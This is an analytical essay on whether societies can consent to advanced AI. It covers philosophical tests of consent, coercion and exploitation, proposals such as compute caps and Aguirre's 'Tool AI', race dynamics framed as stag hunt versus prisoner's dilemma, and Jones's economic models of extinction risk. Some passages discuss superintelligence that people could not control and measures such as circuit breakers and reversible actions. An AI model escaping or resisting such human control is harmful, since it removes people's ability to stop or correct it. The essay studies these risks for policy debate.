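The political theorist Hanna Pitkin concluded in the 1960s that looking for acts of consent was a mistake. As Singh summarizes her argument, Locke makes consent essential but then counts mere residence as consent, so people who never agreed fall under the same laws as those who did. Pitkin proposed judging the moral character of the government instead. On this view, often called hypothetical consent, a government is legitimate if people ought to consent to it, and they may have a duty to resist a tyrannical one.

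A surgeon may not operate on a competent patient who refuses, even if most reasonable patients would have agreed. Likewise, a society should be asked about the bargain even if any reasonable society would accept cures for its diseases. Lazar jokes that hypothetical consent is "not worth the paper it isn't written on". Pitkin's test works better as a check on the terms than as a substitute for asking. It also counts against the invented deal, because people have little reason to accept a company that answers to no regulator for 30 years if they could get the medicines some other way.

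### Knowing what the deal contains

Medical ethics provides the usual model of informed consent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Informed Consent* notes that the requirement gives a single patient with no medical training a veto over many expert physicians. Lazar extends the idea to politics, arguing that authorizing someone to exercise power in secret is like consenting without knowing what you are consenting to.

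He thinks a reasonably competent citizen should be able to find out who made a decision, under what rules and on what evidence, but he does not expect citizens to understand the mathematics of an AI model. Where publishing the evidence would do harm, as with military uses, elected representatives can examine it in private.

The parliament in the example can study drug trials and electricity prices, but most of the models the exemption will cover do not exist yet. Even an honest developer could not describe them, because researchers cannot reliably predict what abilities will appear as models grow. If valid consent required knowing what a new technology would do, no society could have consented to railways or antibiotics.

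People can, however, consent to uncertainty. Volunteers in the first human trial of a drug do not know what it will do to them. Their consent is valid because the researchers admit this and the volunteers can leave as they learn more. Likewise, it is more important that a society can take back control when it can predict less about the effects of giving it up.

Lazar also considers the objection that a sick person would rather have a treatment that works than one that doctors can explain. He replies that the patient can rely on clinical trials and on a trustworthy doctor who wants the same thing the patient does. In the invented deal, trials could show that the medicines work, but they would provide no evidence about the company's other AI. The company's interest in avoiding regulation may also conflict with the country's interest in safety.

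### Being able to refuse

Kiener's *Coercion* reviews arguments that an offer can be coercive, even though offers normally give people an extra option. Joel Feinberg imagined a millionaire who will pay for treatment to save a poor woman's child, but only if she has sex with him. Feinberg thought the offer coercive because she has no acceptable way to refuse it, even though the millionaire did not make the child ill.

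David Zimmerman thought an offer could be coercive only if the person making it also kept the recipient from something better. His example is an employer who offers badly paid work while stopping people from finding jobs elsewhere. *Coercive Wage Offers* adds that the better situation must be technologically and economically feasible, and that workers must strongly prefer it.

If the country in the example already has decent hospitals and a working power grid, it can refuse the deal and bear the loss. If instead an epidemic were killing thousands and only the developer had a treatment, Feinberg would probably call the offer coercive. Zimmerman would call it coercive only if the developer had also kept the country from a better option, for example by buying a rival laboratory and shutting it down.

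Feinberg's test seems too broad. A patient who will die without surgery has no acceptable alternative either, yet surgeons rightly rely on such patients' consent. The surgeon asks for permission he needs to save the patient, while the millionaire uses the child's illness to get something unrelated. The developer might need faster drug approval to deliver its medicines in time, but it doesn't need freedom from regulation for everything else it builds. A desperate country can validly agree to the faster approval, but its agreement to the wider exemption deserves much more suspicion.

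### Better off than what?

In 1969, Robert Nozick made the baseline, the situation against which a proposal is compared, central to the study of coercion. Kiener explains that a threat is a proposal to make people worse off than the baseline if they refuse, while an offer is a proposal to make them better off if they accept. The baseline can be what would normally happen or what morally ought to happen.

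Nozick imagined a slave owner who beats his slave every morning, then one day promises to skip the next beating if the slave performs some task. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with what ought to happen, since nobody may beat or own a slave. Nozick called it a threat because the slave would prefer what ought to happen. Critics objected that a person's preferences should not decide which comparison to use.

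*Power conferring legal rules as coercive offers?* discusses another of Nozick's cases, in which a dealer who usually sells an addict a dose for $20 now also demands that the addict do a disagreeable task. Morally, the dealer should not supply the drug at all, but Nozick still counted the demand as a threat, this time judging it against the usual sale.

The invented deal could similarly turn from an offer into a threat. When parliament first votes, the country has no cheap electricity to lose, so it can accept the offer freely. After 30 years, factories and hospitals may depend on that electricity, and a proposal to renew the supply on the same terms, in return for another exemption, would look much like the dealer's new demand.

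The first proposal is also harder to judge if the country already has a claim to some of the benefits. *Position* (Mushkani, Berard et al., 2025) argues that society produces the data AI depends on and should own it collectively. It also cites the human right to share in scientific advancement. If this argument is right, the developer is partly selling people something they helped to make. That supports a claim to a share of the gains, but not to any particular medicine, because developing it would also have taken the company's own money and research.

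A genuine offer can still take unfair advantage of someone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) presents the philosopher Alan Wertheimer's point that exploitation can benefit both sides. If a hiker lost in the desert pays $1,000 for a bottle of water, the deal saves her life, but she is worse off than if the seller had charged a fair price.

In the example, the two sides can bargain over the length of the exemption. Suppose the developer would supply the medicines and electricity for an exemption of as little as 5 years, and the country would accept up to 30. Any length between those limits leaves both better off than no deal. At 30 years, the developer gets all the gain from cooperating, and the country is no better off than if it had refused.

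Kuyumcuoğlu writes in *Reassessing the Exploitation Charge* that Wertheimer measures a fair price by what the parties would pay in a hypothetical competitive market. Competition among developers might bring the exemption down toward 5 years. But Ruth Sample objected that Wertheimer never explains why a market price is fair, and her objection applies here. If supplies were short, countries bidding against one another could lengthen the exemption again, and competition alone would not make the result fair.

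The developer might reply that it had no duty to sell anything. Richard's *Wage Exploitation as Disequilibrium Price* describes the employment version of this position as the "nonworseness claim", which holds that an employer does no wrong by entering a relationship that benefits both sides if it was free not to enter it. On this view, it would be strange to blame a developer more for selling medicines on harsh terms than for not selling them at all.

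This makes a fair baseline the weakest of the five conditions. The hiker agrees to pay, and she could die if a bystander stopped the sale. An unfair price is a good reason to revise a deal, but it does not show that nobody consented. But this reply works only if everyone who bears the burdens of a deal also benefits from it, and many of the people whom unregulated AI might harm are not parties to the deal.

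### Agreeing on other people's behalf

Locke thought people must keep their own promises but cannot "by any compact whatsoever, bind" their children or posterity. A child born when parliament signed the deal would be 30 before anyone could regulate the company's AI.

His rule is too strict as it stands, since every lasting law applies to people who were too young to vote on it. Hume observed that human generations overlap, unlike those of silkworms and butterflies, so newcomers always join a society with existing rules. But children can usually change those rules when they grow up. The exemption would deny them that power for decades, which is a stronger objection to it than their lack of consent.

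The deal would also affect people in neighboring countries. One principle holds that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. The political theorist Robert Goodin pointed out in 2007 that nobody knows who these people are until the decision has been made, because different choices affect different people. To be sure of including them all, we would have to include everyone whom any possible choice might affect, which could mean giving nearly everyone in the world a vote on nearly everything. A worldwide vote would be much less absurd for superintelligence, which could affect nearly everyone, than for a town's bus timetable.

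A right to refuse would be harder to grant than a right to vote, because if each affected person had a veto, one person could block a project that everyone else needed. Philosophers face a similar problem in the ethics of imposing risk, a literature Madeleine Hayenhjelm and Jonathan Wolff surveyed in 2012. Adding up expected gains and losses can justify exposing a few people to danger for everyone else's benefit. But if each person has a right not to face risks from others, even driving to work seems to violate it.

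Holm (2016), in *A Right against Risk-Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis*, considers two solutions to the problem of paralysis. A risk might violate someone's rights only above a certain threshold, or the right might not be absolute. For activities that are too useful to ban, Endörfer favors a compromise in which those who create the risk compensate others for the harm it causes.

These proposals explain why we can accept driving without asking every pedestrian. The risk from each trip is small, most people benefit from transport, and insurers can pay victims. Compensation could also deal with many ordinary harms from AI, such as fraud or a wrongly denied loan, but not with extinction, because nobody would be left to receive it. Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10 percent chance of extinction would also be above any threshold that still protected people.

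An elected parliament has some authority over people who disagree with it. Lazar bases the right to govern on democratic authorization, which does not require every citizen to agree, and the losing side can try to win the next election. But the parliament's majority cannot accept serious risks for the neighbors, because they have no vote in its elections.

### Being able to change one's mind

John Stuart Mill defended people's freedom to make bad choices about their own lives, but he made an exception for selling oneself into slavery. In *On Liberty* (1859), he argued that the principle of freedom cannot require that a person be "free not to be free", because we respect people's choices for the sake of their liberty, and selling oneself into slavery ends that liberty.

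The invented exemption is far milder than slavery, because the country would still govern everything else and would regain its power after 30 years. But Mill added that people should perhaps have some liberty to withdraw from any agreement that isn't about money. Lazar similarly argues that authorization must be public, partly so that people can know whether it is still in force and reverse it if necessary.

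Locke thought express consent made someone a permanent member of a society unless its government dissolved or expelled them. Binding promises can also have practical benefits. A company may refuse to build a power station if the next government can change the rules, so a country that commits to keeping them may get a better offer.

A country can give investors security without giving up the power to regulate by promising to repay the developer's investment if it ends the exemption early. Many contracts include a similar charge for leaving, and the debt would fall under Mill's exception for money. The country would have to be able to afford the repayment, or else its citizens would be in much the same position as the man on Hume's ship.

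### Changing one term at a time

As written, the deal fails on information, authority and withdrawal. It passes on alternatives if the country has decent hospitals and a working power grid, and its price is unfair if a 5-year exemption would have been enough. Changing individual terms has quite different effects:

| Changed term | What improves | What remains wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The developer publishes all its test results | Parliament understands today's models | It still knows little about models in year 20 |
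| Several companies offer similar medicines and electricity | The country can refuse more easily, and the exemption may get shorter | Neighbors still bear risks they did not accept |
| 90 percent of voters approve the deal in a referendum | Far more citizens have actually agreed | Neither neighbors nor future voters have |
| The exemption covers only AI that designs medicines | Outsiders probably face less risk | The country cannot stop a system that turns out to be dangerous |
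| Parliament can repeal the exemption if it repays the investment | Citizens can act on new information | They may depend too heavily on the electricity to use that power |
| The exemption lasts 3 years | Parliament has less to predict, and control returns sooner | Three years may be enough to cause permanent harm |

Shortening the term helps with more of the conditions than any other change. It also makes the exemption less valuable to the developer, so the developer might offer fewer medicines or none. A society that insists on valid consent may therefore have to accept smaller benefits. It should also arrange another source of electricity before the three years end, so that it can refuse to renew.

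Most of the trouble with the original deal comes from the exemption. If the developer asked for money instead, the price might still be too high, but the government could regulate the company's AI and stop it if necessary.

### Nobody asked

AI development has gone ahead without any such agreement with the public. On October 22, 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced technology, published the Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) listed the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the political strategist Steve Bannon among its supporters. The AI Safety Newsletter later counted more than 50,000 signatures.

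*Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) quotes the institute's executive director, Anthony Aguirre: "Nobody developing these AI systems has been asking humanity if this is OK." Aguirre added that the institute had asked in a poll.

The statement's proposed prohibition would treat public silence as refusal, whereas developers may now continue unless a government stops them. Its two conditions cover some of what valid consent requires, since scientific consensus would improve the information available and a controllable system would be easier to stop. But the statement does not define "strong public buy-in", leaving open how much support is enough, who would measure it and whether one country's public could agree for the rest. Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* rejects the whole proposal as futile and potentially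 dangerous.

Defenders of AI development can reply that no major technology ever had explicit consent. Nobody held a world vote on electricity, cars or the internet, and requiring one might have kept all three from people who needed them. Hume similarly called consent the "best and most sacred" foundation of government, but thought it had hardly ever existed, so governments must also have other foundations. He noted that even in England's revolution of 1688, a majority of seven hundred people decided for nearly ten million.

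Elected governments have a claim to speak for the public because voters can replace them. This is a good reason not to require a separate vote on every new technology. Governments allowed leaded gasoline for decades without asking each driver or pedestrian, then banned it once they accepted that it was harmful. Allowing it was a bad decision, but they were able to reverse it.

Permission of this kind is probably enough for chatbots and driverless taxis. It is weaker when a legislature has failed to act, because voters cannot easily tell whether their representatives approve of a technology or have not yet addressed it. Lazar observes that companies often govern parts of digital life because states have not done so.

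Even a deliberate vote by one legislature would not be enough to consent to superintelligence, because a serious mistake could be permanent and affect the whole world. A citizens' assembly, a group of people chosen by lot to hear evidence and deliberate, could help a country decide what it wants. But Americans cannot accept the risk of extinction on behalf of Brazilians, no matter how carefully they deliberate or how many of them vote for it.

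## Whether the choice is single and unavoidable

Asking a society for its consent makes sense only if the society has something to decide, and two common claims suggest that it doesn't. One is that AI comes as a package, so a society that wants the cures must also accept the dangers and leave developers free to build what they like. The other is that somebody will build the technology whatever a given society decides, so refusing it is pointless.

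Either claim could be true without the other. A country might be unable to stop foreign companies from building superintelligence but still able to keep AI out of its courts.

### Taking the package apart

Unbundling means splitting an offer presented as a whole into parts that people can accept, refuse or change separately. With AI, a society faces at least five decisions:

- Which capabilities should developers build? A system that reads X-rays does not need to write software.
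- How fast should they go? A government can require months of testing before a developer trains a more powerful model.
- What may people use AI for? The law can let doctors consult a model and forbid insurers to reject claims with it.
- Who should own it? The owners could be shareholders, a state, a charity or the users.
- Who pays when it does harm? The cost can fall on the developer, on the business that used the model or on the victim.

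The answers affect one another, so a society can't choose each one independently. For example, a developer that has to pay for accidents will probably test for longer, which means a liability rule also changes the pace. But a society often has more than one way to get the result it wants.

Developers tend to treat the question about capabilities as technical. OpenAI's charter defines artificial general intelligence (AGI), the company's stated goal, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, point out that this definition ranks paid work above other kinds. Another influential definition leaves out physical tasks, while Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak proposed testing whether a machine can enter an ordinary American home and make coffee. Laboratories pursuing these goals would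 build different machines, so choosing among the goals is partly a political decision. But political choice has limits, because some abilities may be impossible to get separately.

In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980), the political theorist Langdon Winner offered a way to tell when a technology leaves room for choice. He described a mechanical tomato harvester, developed by University of California researchers, that only large farms could afford. The number of tomato growers in the state fell from about 4,000 to about 600 in roughly a decade, and by the late 1970s about 32,000 jobs had been lost. A cheaper harvester for small farms, or public help for the workers, would have led to a different outcome, even with tomatoes picked by machine.

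Winner thought other technologies require a particular political order, or at least fit one much better than the alternatives. His clearest example was the atom bomb, which is so dangerous that any country with one needs a strict chain of command to control it. A democracy can only try to stop that hierarchy from spreading to the rest of its government.

Different kinds of AI fall on different sides of Winner's line. AI that reads X-rays is compatible with almost any arrangement of hospitals. Training a frontier model takes so much computing power that it favors large organizations, but they could be private, public or international. Superintelligence may be more like the atomic bomb. If people could not control it, a society that built it would have chosen an order in which people are not in charge, whatever its laws. The package claim might therefore be true of superintelligence but of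 almost no other AI.

### Powerful tools without superintelligence

Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute takes roughly that view. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) defines AGI as the combination of high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence. A driverless car is autonomous but can only drive, and a chess program plays better than any human but can only play chess. A system with all three properties at the level of the best humans could replace people entirely, and Aguirre argues that nobody could reliably predict or control one far beyond that level.

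He wants governments to stop developers from building that combination and to encourage what he calls "Tool AI", which can be extremely capable as long as it lacks at least one of the three properties. His plan has four parts:

1. Developers report how much computing power they use to train and run their models.
2. Governments cap that amount, with security features in the chips helping to enforce the limit.
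3. Developers of systems that combine all three properties are strictly liable, meaning they pay for harm even if they were not careless. Developers of more limited systems get legal protection.
4. Safety requirements rise with the danger, and developers of the riskiest systems have to show that they can control them before building them.

Aguirre thinks governments could enforce this because only a few companies make the specialized chips. He doesn't permanently rule out more powerful systems, but he wants humanity as a whole to decide deliberately whether to build them.

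Aguirre's plan assumes that tools can supply most of the gains, and they may not. AI researchers use the term "bitter lesson" for the idea that general methods using more computing power eventually beat methods built on human expertise. For example, language models made it fairly easy to build a translation program, which once took specialists years. A system that looks for new medicines might similarly work best if it can read all of biology, write its own software and plan its own experiments. Such a system would have a good deal of all three properties that Aguirre wants to keep apart.

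In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept the bitter lesson for AI methods but say it has never been close to true for finished products. They note that social media feeds run on general machine learning and still need around a million lines of other code. That example is weak now that AI writes so much code, but their comparison of chess and driving is stronger. The program AlphaZero mastered chess in a few hours by playing against itself, while driverless cars took more than two decades because each round of learning had to be safe for other people on the road.

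Medicines have to be tested on patients, so a cap on the most powerful models might delay cures by less than it delays the models. It could still delay some cures, and nobody knows how many, so a society that adopts Aguirre's plan should expect to give up some benefits. It would keep the benefits that existing models can provide, unless the cap also covered those models. That exception matters more now than when Aguirre wrote, because developers now sell general systems that work unsupervised for long periods, and some of them might exceed his limits.

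### Deciding at the point of use

Narayanan and Kapoor also want AI to remain a tool that people control, but they would mostly leave developers free to build. They call AI "normal," meaning that it resembles electricity or the internet, which changed the world over decades. They distinguish between inventing new AI methods, creating products, and spreading those products through society. Most benefits and harms, they argue, come from the spread, which gives people many opportunities to decide.

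Narayanan and Kapoor's main historical example is electricity. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, productivity figures showed little benefit. The gains came when factory owners redesigned their buildings around production lines and reorganized the work. Narayanan and Kapoor say their argument would hold even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast, because organizations would still need time to change.

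A technology can spread slowly without anyone choosing where it goes, so slow adoption is not the same as public control. But Narayanan and Kapoor also describe forms of control between trusting the AI completely and having a person approve its every action. Auditors can test a system before a hospital buys it. Engineers can limit its access to the records it needs, make its actions reversible and add a circuit breaker that stops it when something goes wrong.

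In *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, Mounk objected to the word "normal", saying that something on the scale of electricity is, in some senses, "pretty abnormal". Narayanan agreed that people should take AI very seriously. He made a larger qualification in AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a talk to machine learning researchers, where he said the framework is correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example through AI that improves itself. That exception is substantial, since Claude already makes most of the contributions to Anthropic's code.

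Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with Aguirre most clearly about whether governments can restrict the models themselves. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they argue that limits on nuclear weapons were at least somewhat enforceable because the weapons need enriched uranium, and that AI has no such bottleneck. They expect restrictions to gain a few months before dangerous capabilities "inevitably become widely available". They would rather put the effort into resilience, such as better computer security in hospitals and stricter screening of orders for synthetic DNA. Although both are prominent critics of technological determinism, they think AI's capabilities will spread whatever governments do, but that its effects on society are not inevitable.

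Aguirre would answer that governments can control AI through chips, much as they control nuclear weapons through uranium. That seems right for training new frontier models, which takes enormous numbers of chips. Narayanan and Kapoor seem right about existing models, because once a developer lets people download a model, no government can get all the copies back. A society can ban a use of AI after seeing its effects, but it has to decide whether to allow the release of a dangerous model beforehand.

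### Whether partial acceptance can last

A society might accept AI one use at a time and still end up accepting all of it, because competition can push people to delegate more than they want to. *The Silent Consensus* describes this pressure on companies. *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, a chapter of Aguirre's essay *Keep The Future Human*, extends the worry to students, artists and military commanders.

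Narayanan and Kapoor expect markets to limit this process, since AI that people control poorly makes too many mistakes to be profitable. They cite driverless cars, where Waymo had a strong safety culture and became the market leader, while its more aggressive rival Cruise lost its license and closed. But they also describe how this check failed in social media, where companies competed to make their feeds more absorbing. Researchers still can't agree how much harm the feeds did, so customers and regulators did little to punish the companies.

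The two cases differ in how easily people can trace harm to its cause. A crash happens at a known time and place and involves a known manufacturer. But if a company's managers gradually stop understanding their own business, there may be no event to investigate until something goes badly wrong. Markets are therefore a poor defense against the kind of dependence Aguirre describes.

Winner noted that people have the most freedom to choose when a technology is new, before investment and habit have fixed it in place. Unbundling is easiest at the start for the same reason, and a society that wants to keep its options open has to pay to do so. For instance, a hospital can keep training radiologists after AI reads most of its scans, and a bank can practice running without its AI supplier. Both measures would look wasteful in an ordinary year, and a competitor that skipped them would have lower costs.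 A rule that binds every hospital or bank removes that disadvantage within one country, but not against competitors abroad.

### Is AI coming anyway?

Technological determinism is the view that technology develops by its own logic and that society can only adapt. It is hard to defend in that form, since some countries have refused nuclear power or genetically modified crops while their neighbors accepted them. But writers can make a technology's arrival seem inevitable without arguing that it is.

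Barkett (2026), in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, finds this in two essays from the autumn of 2024, Altman's *The Intelligence Age* and Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*. The method is critical discourse analysis, a form of close reading that examines how a text's wording presents social arrangements, what it leaves out and how its claims relate to the writer's position. Barkett identifies four moves that both essays share:

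- The writer distances himself from hype, then makes enormous predictions. Amodei dislikes AI leaders who talk like prophets, and goes on to foresee a doubled human lifespan.
- AI appears as the next stage of history. Altman lists the Stone, Agricultural and Industrial Ages, then describes a path to the Intelligence Age.
- The writer admits risks, but the admission changes none of the predictions.
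- The companies seem indispensable, though neither essay discusses competitors, revenue or investors.

Altman sums up the technical history in three words, "deep learning worked". Barkett observes that this leaves out everyone who funded the research and could have chosen not to. Because two rival companies with different cultures produced such similar essays, Barkett concludes that the similarity comes at least partly from the position both companies are in rather than their leaders' personalities.

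Two essays are weak evidence for a claim about an industry, and Barkett allows that imitation or shared market pressures may explain part of the resemblance. The study also includes no comparable company that wrote differently, and doesn't examine whether readers believed the essays. Some of the readings are strained. Amodei's sentence about where humanity "was already headed" concerns democracy and the rule of law, and it begins "If not inevitably". Altman wrote that the path to the Intelligence Age is paved with "human will", which people can withhold. Both men have since called for slower development, which would be pointless if they thought nobody could change the pace.

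Barkett shows that both essays leave out slower or differently governed versions of the future. That is a good reason not to accept inevitability just because a developer asserts it, but the claim can still be true even if it serves the developer's interests. One version of the claim also does not depend on determinism.

### The race as a game

In the race argument, everyone is free to stop but afraid to. Suppose two rival countries each choose either to pace AI, developing it slowly enough to make it safe, or to race. The invented numbers below show how good each outcome is for one country. The rival faces the same payoffs.

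| | The rival paces | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| The country paces | 4 | 0 |
| The country races | 3 | 2 |

Both countries do best if both pace. But a country that paces alone gets nothing, so its choice depends on *p*, the chance that its rival paces. Pacing is worth 4*p* on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Pacing is therefore better when *p* is more than two thirds. A country that puts the chance at 60 percent will race, even though it would prefer that both pace.

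Now suppose that racing alone is worth 5 instead of 3, perhaps because the winner gains lasting military superiority. Racing is then worth 2 + 3*p*, which is more than 4*p* for every value of *p*. A country does better by racing even if it is certain that the rival will pace. Both therefore race and get 2 each, when they could have had 4 each by pacing, as in the prisoner's dilemma.

The version with a 3 is called a stag hunt, after a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but any one of them can leave to catch a hare. The political scientist Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, argue in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (September 2026) that the AI race is a stag hunt. In their comparison, the stag is AI developed slowly enough to be made safe, and the hare is a temporary lead, which "might ruin everyone,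 the leader included".

Landemore and Tang see two such races, one inside the other. American companies compete with each other, and the United States competes with China. The main argument that American companies and officials make against binding rules is that the country might lose to China, so ending the international race would also remove the best excuse for the domestic one.

The remedy depends on which game the two sides are playing. In a stag hunt, each side needs only good evidence that the other is pacing. Landemore and Tang therefore ask for inspections and a witness everyone trusts, a role they would give to a citizens' assembly. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, but Landemore and Tang doubt that these evaluators could reassure a rival government, because the companies engage them and they apply the companies' own risk thresholds.

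In a prisoner's dilemma, the countries would need both proof that the rival is pacing and a penalty that made racing alone worth less than 4. If they faced the same choice repeatedly, the threat that the rival would race in the next round might serve as that penalty, but not if one side could win permanently in the first round.

### Which game is it?

Calls for restraint are poor evidence of which game countries are in. In both games, even a country that intends to race has a reason to call for pacing, because it is better off if its rival paces. The game theorist Robert Aumann made this point about stag hunts in 1990. Altman and Elon Musk's enthusiasm for Amodei's September call to ease the pace is therefore compatible with either game.

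Knowing how a lone racer would fare would be more informative. If racing probably ends with AI out of control, the leader suffers along with everyone else, and racing alone may be worth even less than 3. If the leader's AI stays obedient, racing alone could be worth far more than 5. A government that valued dominance highly enough might race even if the risk of extinction were as high as Hubinger's estimate.

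Aguirre adds that being first is not enough to win, because the leader would also have to stop everyone else from catching up. Nuclear-armed rivals would expect this and might attack first. This argument makes racing alone less attractive only to governments that believe it.

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind without the help they get from following them, such as training on American models' answers and copying methods that have already worked. If American developers slowed down, Chinese developers would get less of this help, which would affect how long the American lead lasted.

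ChinaTalk concludes that limiting American companies' computing power would shrink the lead but probably not eliminate it, and that holding back finished models for longer might not shrink it at all. If that is right, the United States would get a payoff above 0 by pacing alone. If that payoff were 1, the trust it needs would fall from two thirds to one half. However, the estimate supports a slowdown of months and provides little evidence about one that lasts for years.

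How a country behaves when it is ahead may be the best test of whether it is in a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma, since in a stag hunt it should be willing to slow down once it feels safe. For *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead over China would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. Amodei wrote that democracies can slow down by no more than their lead, and should keep that lead "as large as possible". If no lead is large enough, the United States will behave as if it were in a prisoner's dilemma.

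Qian thinks the cause is largely psychological. She says Americans mistake Chinese ambitions for achievements and a few impressive examples for the whole industry. Companies have encouraged the fear. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces this back to at least 2018, when Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling President Trump that "America Must Win the AI War". Two countries could therefore be in a stag hunt but play it as a prisoner's dilemma because they misjudge the payoffs. In that case, better information about China's AI would be as valuable as an inspection.

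The table gives both countries 4 when both pace, but the American proposals would have China pace from second place. Qi (2026) reports in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, published in the state-run Global Times, that Chinese experts see American calls to slow down as another way to contain China. The newspaper has an obvious interest in saying so, but a Chinese official who read Amodei's essay could reasonably reach the same view. If pacing from behind is worth less to China than the 3 it would get by racing alone, China will race whatever the United States does. The demand for the largest possible lead may therefore undermine the agreement that the lead is supposed to enable.

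Both governments show some signs of taking the danger seriously. According to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026), fear of catastrophic risk put AI at the top of the agenda for a meeting between the two presidents. The evidence doesn't settle which strategic game the two governments are in, but it counts against the claim that any American slowdown would give China the lead.

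### What a single country can still decide

The race argument applies mainly to the pace of development and to military uses. A country that lets hospitals use unsafe AI harms mostly its own patients, so Narayanan and Kapoor see little reason for countries to race to allow it. They leave military AI out of their analysis. Races between companies in one country are also easier to stop. American meatpackers and steamboat operators once competed by neglecting safety, until regulation made them bear more of the cost of that neglect.

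Brazil has no frontier developer, so it is nearly true that others will build the most powerful models whatever it does. It can still decide what its banks and police may do with AI, who is liable when a system fails, and whether the public owns any of the computers that run it. The Netherlands has no leading AI developer either, but the most advanced chips depend on machines from the Dutch company ASML, so the Dutch government's export decisions can affect how fast other countries develop AI.

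## Economic models of how much risk the gains are worth

A country that could slow AI down would still have to decide whether to. Several economists treat this decision as a gamble and ask how large a chance of catastrophe the gains are worth. To compare growth with death, they measure both in utility, a number for how good people's lives are, with zero for being dead. They favor a gamble if it raises utility on average.

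### A worked example

Suppose life today is worth 6 units of utility. An AI would make everybody ten times richer, but it has a chance *p* of killing everybody first. If the richer life is worth *u*, the gamble is worth (1 − *p*) × *u* on average, so a society should accept it if *p* is below 1 − 6/*u*.

Economists often assume logarithmic utility, in which every tenfold rise in consumption adds about 2.3 units of utility. Such a rise would increase the value of life from 6 to 8.3, and the society would accept up to about a 28 percent chance of extinction to get it (1 − 6/8.3).

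Extra money may lose its value faster than logarithmic utility implies. Economists measure how fast with a number called risk aversion, which is 1 for logarithmic utility. If risk aversion is 2, utility in this example is 7 − 1/*c*, where *c* is consumption as a multiple of today's. Becoming ten times richer then adds only 0.9 units of utility, and the limit falls to about 13 percent.

The gap widens as the gain in consumption grows. For a hundredfold rise, the limit is 43 percent with logarithmic utility but 14 percent with risk aversion of 2. In the second case, even infinite consumption would hardly raise the limit, because utility can never go above 7.

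The limit also depends on how much life is worth today. If it were worth only 3 units and the gain were still 0.9, the limit would be 23 percent, because people would have less to lose.

### Growth against extinction

The Stanford economist Charles Jones values a year of life at roughly six times what the average person consumes in a year. Common American estimates put the value of that year at about $250,000, and average consumption is about $40,000.

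Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, first asks how long a society should run an AI that makes the economy grow at a rate *g* but adds a risk *δ* of extinction for every year of use. After *T* years, consumption has grown by a factor of e^(*gT*), and the chance that humanity has survived is e^(−*δT*). The society should stop when

*v*(*c*) = *g*/*δ*,

where *v*(*c*) is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. This ratio rises as people get richer, since they have more to lose and need the extra money less.

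Jones sets annual growth at 10 percent and annual risk at 1 percent, so the society should continue until *v* has risen from 6 to 10. With logarithmic utility, that takes 40 years and makes people 55 times richer, at a total risk of about one in three. With risk aversion of 2, it takes four and a half years and makes people 57 percent richer, at a total risk of 4 percent.

If the yearly risk is 2 percent, *g*/*δ* is 5, which is below 6, so the society should never start using AI, rather than use it for 40 years as it should when the risk is 1 percent. Jones calls both risk figures "completely made up".

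His second model has a single risk of extinction at the start, followed by permanently faster growth. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year. The highest acceptable risks are:

| What AI brings | Risk aversion near 1 | Risk aversion of 2 | Risk aversion of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent growth | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Infinite consumption at once | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
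| 10 percent growth and half the death rate | 57% | 29% | 26.5% |

With risk aversion of 2, the highest risk worth accepting for growth alone is well below the 13 percent in the worked example, because people in Jones's model would get richer even without AI and have to wait for the extra gains.

### Why longer lives change the answer

In the model, halving the death rate doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years and raises the limit on acceptable extinction risk from about 5 percent to 29 percent. An extra dollar is worth less to people as they get richer, but an extra year of life stays valuable. Jones says longer lives and extinction risk are "in the same units".

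The limit on acceptable risk here depends almost entirely on longer lives. Jones's equation gives a limit of about 26 percent when the death rate is halved, even without faster growth.

Suppose safer, more specialized AI could halve the death rate anyway. The more dangerous AI would then add only faster growth, and the limit from the same equation would drop to about 4 percent. The economic case for running a large risk therefore depends heavily on whether the cures need superintelligence.

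Giving more weight to future people can raise or lower the acceptable risk. If AI doesn't lengthen lives, the acceptable risk falls toward zero as future people count for more, since extinction would deprive them of everything. If AI does lengthen lives, the acceptable risk rises above 90 percent in one of Jones's examples, partly because the birth rate stays constant while the death rate falls, so the population grows faster forever. In a simpler version with the same number of births each year, doubling the length of life justifies a risk of up to 50 percent.

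Jones notes that he leaves out safety research and the possibility of waiting for it. Houlden (2024) added both in an extension of *The AI Dilemma*. The original calculation of the best pauses contained an error, and a correction in August 2025 showed that a pause was worthwhile in some additional cases.

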